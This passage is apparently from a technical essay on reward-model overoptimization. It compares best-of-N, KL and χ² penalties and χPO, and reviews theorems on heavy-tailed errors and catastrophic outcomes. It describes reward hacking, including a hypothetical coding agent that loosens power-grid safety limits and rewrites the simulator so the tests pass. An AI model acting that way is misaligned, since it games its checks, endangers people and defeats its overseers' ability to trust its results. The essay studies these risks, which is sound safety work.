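The table also includes the policies with the highest average score at a given KL or χ² divergence. The last column gives the chance that each rule picks one of the top 0.01% of outputs.

| Rule | KL in nats | χ² | Largest ratio | Average proxy reward | Chance of a top 0.01% output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 49 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.0% |
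| Top 1% | 4.61 | 99 | 100 | 2.67 | 1.0% |
| Top 2% | 3.91 | 49 | 50 | 2.42 | 0.5% |
| Top 2.7% | 3.62 | 36 | 37 | 2.31 | 0.4% |
| Best policy at this KL | 3.62 | 1,380 | No limit | 2.69 | 15% |
| Best policy at this χ² | 3.69 | 49 | No limit | 2.52 | 1.5% |

The best policy at a given KL divergence is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. If scores are normally distributed, it raises the mean score by √(2K) standard deviations for K nats, the most possible, which is 2.69 here. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new policy and the original, so a policy can make a few outputs far more likely while adding little to the divergence. The best policy at a given χ² divergence never produces outputs that score below a cutoff, and above the cutoff its ratio rises linearly with the score. Best-of-100 comes within 0.01 of that policy's score. If the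 ratio itself is capped, no policy scores higher than top-fraction sampling, which makes every output in the top fraction more likely by the same factor, as Taylor proved for quantilizers.

If errors in the score are small and well-behaved, a higher proxy reward means a higher true reward, and the KL-optimal policy is rightly ranked first. But if the top 0.01% of outputs score highly because of a scoring error and do serious harm, that policy produces them 15% of the time, about 40 times as often as the top-fraction rule with the same KL divergence. The right measure therefore depends on which errors the developer is worried about.

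The order also depends on how the scores are distributed. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies a case in which best-of-N is exactly the KL-optimal policy, where scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. With a finite number of possible outputs, the match is only approximate, but the gap shrinks to zero as the number of outputs grows.

### A small divergence can hide an enormous error

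When scores are normally distributed, a KL limit also limits the average score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is no longer true when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. For any chosen number and any KL limit above zero, some policy then stays within the limit and has an average score above that number.

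Their construction takes a very high score t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these scores is more than t, together they add at least c to the average. As t grows, they become so rare that they hardly affect the KL divergence. For example, the base policy's scores might exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, with c = 10.

| Score t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance of exceeding t, after | KL in nats | χ² | Largest ratio |
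|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |

The average score rises by about 15 in every row. If true rewards have a light tail, the policy in the last row must have nearly the same average true reward as the base policy, so almost all of the gain is error. A developer who watched only the KL divergence would think the policy had barely changed.

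A ratio cap of 100 rules out all three policies. The highest average score it allows is that of the base policy's top 1%, about 7 here, compared with 1.5 for the base policy overall. Expected hidden harm can't exceed 100 times its level under the base policy, however heavy the tail. The cap doesn't guarantee that the true reward will improve, though.

Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, not that training finds them. They expect ordinary training with a KL penalty to find other policies more often, though they think a fixed KL limit is likely to leave the true reward near its starting level if errors are heavy-tailed. They also tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial text against the larger model found a sequence that scored only 1.9 above average and was extremely improbable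 under the base policy. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Capping the reward also prevents this form of the problem, because no error can then be large enough to make up for its rarity. But clipping can also hide real differences between extreme results, so a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

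Light tails aren't sufficient for safety, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if it has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, this can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In their example, excellent and terrible answers get accurate scores, while middling answers get very noisy ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise, so extreme selection returns the true reward to average. They suggest that some kind of dependence between the errors and the true reward explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found declines even though the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

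A threshold has the same weakness as it gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues analyze a rule that accepts any output scoring at least t, which they say could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. If errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted outputs falls back toward the base level as t rises. With a standard normal true reward, the base level is 0. Under the power-law errors from the table, a threshold of 3 accepts about 10% of outputs, with an average true reward of 1.3. A threshold of 10 accepts 0.1%, with an average of 0.3, and a threshold of 100 accepts one in a million, with an average of 0.03.

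### Chi-squared limits

In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence grows while the KL divergence shrinks. Squaring the ratios makes very large ones expensive. It also gives a direct guarantee about errors, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states in a general form:

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error under π₀.

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. A developer can estimate it by checking the scores of ordinary outputs, without knowing what the optimized policy will do. Suppose this error is 0.1. Best-of-100 has a χ² divergence of 49, so the average error of its outputs is at most √50 × 0.1, or about 0.7. For the KL-optimal policy in the first table, the bound is 3.7, which is more than the policy's gain in proxy reward.

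The guarantee is weaker than a ratio cap's in one respect, because it requires the squared errors to have a finite average, while a ratio cap needs only a finite average harm. Rare large errors dominate the average squared error, and a sample of ordinary outputs can easily miss them. The χ² divergence is therefore a compromise that penalizes large ratios heavily but still allows one if the output is rare enough.

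Huang, Zhan and colleagues turned this into a training method called χPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, so that training penalizes both the χ² and KL divergences. If true rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the ideal policy's largest ratio is roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) for a KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of up to about 22,000.

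In one of their examples, a base policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each appear once in 2,000 responses. One is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining answers. The training comparisons include neither rare answer, so the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.05 and only a KL penalty, the worthless rare answer makes up about 96% of the trained policy's responses. With the χ² term added, its share is about 0.5%, and the decent answer's is over 99%. Even at the best β for the KL penalty alone, about 0.145, the decent answer's share is only 94%.

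They also compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the training data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
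| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Each row compares the methods at equal β but not at equal pressure. χPO stayed much closer to the starting model, so part of its advantage comes from moving less. The methods' best results, both in the first row, are within the margin of error of each other. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen setting, but not that it produces better summaries when a developer tunes both methods well.

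*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same idea on drafts instead of training. Its sampling rule accepts or rejects drafts to approximate the best policy under a χ² penalty. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new rule's accuracy rose and then leveled off. The penalty sets the pressure, so beyond a certain point more drafts only make the approximation more exact. The result agrees with the theory, but the developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

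The same paper proves a limit that applies to every selection rule, contests and thresholds included. Suppose a good policy would always give one excellent answer, and the base policy gives that answer 1% of the time. The average ratio between the two policies, which the paper calls the coverage coefficient C, is 100. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is ε, then in the worst case no rule can get closer to the good policy's true reward than

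¼ · √C · ε.

With ε = 0.05, the unavoidable gap is 0.125. If the base policy gave the excellent answer 4% of the time, C would be 25 and the gap would halve. A better source of drafts therefore lowers this gap, which no rule for choosing among the drafts can do.

### A search without limits

All of these rules start from a base policy and move a limited distance from it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent with no such limit. The agent knows exactly how its environment responds to every policy, and it picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist," meaning it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

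They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the grid shuts down to prevent damage. A very capable agent could loosen the limits to prevent these shutdowns, then rewrite the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

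Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between two reference points, "contemporary value" and "primordial value". Contemporary value is the best average true reward available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is what the designer gets when a fully capable agent maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit its goal.

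Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The function d(a, b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The quantity p measures attainability. It is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it aimed at the easiest outcome to attain, averaged over the environments it might face.

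A simple case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can attain only some of them. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a thousand is attainable, while random behavior produces a safe outcome 99% of the time. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. It is as if someone had sorted the outcomes into 1,000 groups, and the agent will have access to one group that nobody can predict. The agent then takes the highest-scoring outcome in its group. To be safe, the proxy needs a safe favorite in nearly every group, like a contingency plan with 1,000 entries. For a 90% chance of safety, each entry takes at least

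0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits,

so the whole proxy needs at least 8,500. A proxy with no information would be safe 0.1% of the time, far less often than random behavior.

### How large is the requirement?

A total of 8,500 bits is about a kilobyte, which is no obstacle. If only one outcome in a billion were attainable, the total would be about a gigabyte, and developers already train language models on far more human writing than that. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the plan needs millions or billions of entries. But the theorem concerns the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, singling out a safe one takes about 40 bits, however long its description is.

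The requirement is also high because the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences aren't independent in this way. For example, someone who learns that chlorine bleach ruins one wool sweater knows that it will ruin the next one too.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, assuming independence only between groups. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the power stays on" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent can nearly always reach one of them. If an agent could reach a given group half the time, the multiplier in the simple case would fall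 from 1,000 to 2, and the requirement from 8,500 bits to 17. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how finely human values divide the possible outcomes, which nobody has measured.

A second assumption is that the results an agent can bring about are unrelated to what the designer wants. But people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so the results within easy reach probably include more good ones than chance would suggest. The theorem also covers only objectives that the designer fixes in advance. An agent that keeps asking for feedback can learn about the outcomes that have turned out to be attainable, so the designer doesn't have to plan for all the others.

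Even so, the theorem describes a real mechanism. When an agent can reach more outcomes, its objective has to score more of them correctly, so the same objective can work for a weak agent and fail for a strong one.

### "Goldilocks' Law"

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent's objective now includes a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive λ at which the agent does better than contemporary value. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they really turn out.

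The proof builds a proxy by adding a lot of independent noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, η · r*. At λ = 0, the agent picks among the uninformed policies at random. As the pressure λ starts to rise, the average true reward increases at a rate of η times the variance of those policies' true values. Suppose there are two such policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η = 0.1. The average starts at 0.5 and at first rises by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per unit of pressure.

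The law therefore shows only that some useful combination exists. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is, how to find the right λ, or whether a developer's actual proxy is one of the good ones. The claim in the paper's abstract that constraining capabilities the right amount leads to "valuable outcomes" is more optimistic than the proof justifies.

### Measuring how much an agent undoes

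In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy replaced their definition of catastrophe. The old one relied on a guess about what a powerful agent with an unrelated goal would do to its environment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they consider this a problem because a definition shouldn't depend on facts that are so hard to establish.

The new definition has different reference points. Baseline value V∅ is the true reward if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value V⊥ is the true reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which they formalize as the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

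V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅.

η is the share of the existing benefits that the agent undoes. In the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent years building and will keep improving. The orthogonal value is the value of a world filled with random blocks or only air. Losing the city would be a catastrophe, but the worst case would be even worse, such as a city built entirely of giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them. An agent that knocks over a vase reduces the value only slightly below the baseline, so η is close to zero.

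The definition uses averages, so an agent can satisfy it while risking catastrophe. In the paper's grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0 and no course of events is worth more than 10. An agent that achieves 9 in nine cases out of ten and destroys everything in the tenth would average 8.1, which counts as an improvement on having no agent. The March theorem still uses the old reference points, so a conclusion in the new terms would need a new proof.

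### Where the candidates come from

The theorem allows ties, so it also covers pass/fail objectives, which don't require the best outcome. An agent that maximizes such an objective looks for a policy that is certain to pass. If several policies qualify, the agent in the model chooses among them by a fixed order unrelated to human preferences. This is equivalent to checking all attainable outcomes in an arbitrary order and stopping at the first one that passes.

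Suppose, as in the simple case, that 0.1% of outcomes are safe, and that a test passes all of them but only 1% of the unsafe ones. Unsafe outcomes that pass then make up about 1% of all outcomes, so an agent that searches all outcomes and stops at the first one that passes is safe only 9% of the time. If leaving the agent switched off is safe 99% of the time and an unrelated course of events is safe 0.1% of the time, the agent is 0.91-catastrophic under the November definition. For the agent to be safe 90% of the time, the test could pass no more than about one in 9,000 unsafe outcomes.

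Now suppose the system draws its candidates from random behavior, which is safe 99% of the time, and uses the same test. The table also shows what happens if the system ranks the candidates and always gives the highest scores to the unsafe outcomes that pass.

| Source of candidates | Chance of safety, first one that passes | Chance of safety, highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from ordinary behavior | 99.99% | 99% |
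| All attainable outcomes | 9% | About 0% |

Changing the source does far more damage here than changing the rule. The test is equally accurate in every cell, but only one draw in 10,000 from ordinary behavior is both unsafe and able to pass. This is also why a quantilizer falls outside the theorem. It starts from ordinary behavior, so its choice depends on how likely people are to take an action as well as on where the action leads.

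Ranking matters again when the pool is large enough. In a million draws from the same ordinary behavior, about 100 are unsafe but still pass, and a system that takes the highest score will almost certainly pick one of them. A system that stops at the first pass is still safe 99.99% of the time, because it almost never goes beyond the first draw or two. A very capable agent can get the effect of a million draws without making them, by working out which action would score highest. Asking such an agent to stop at an acceptable outcome helps only if it searches for that outcome among the things people ordinarily do.
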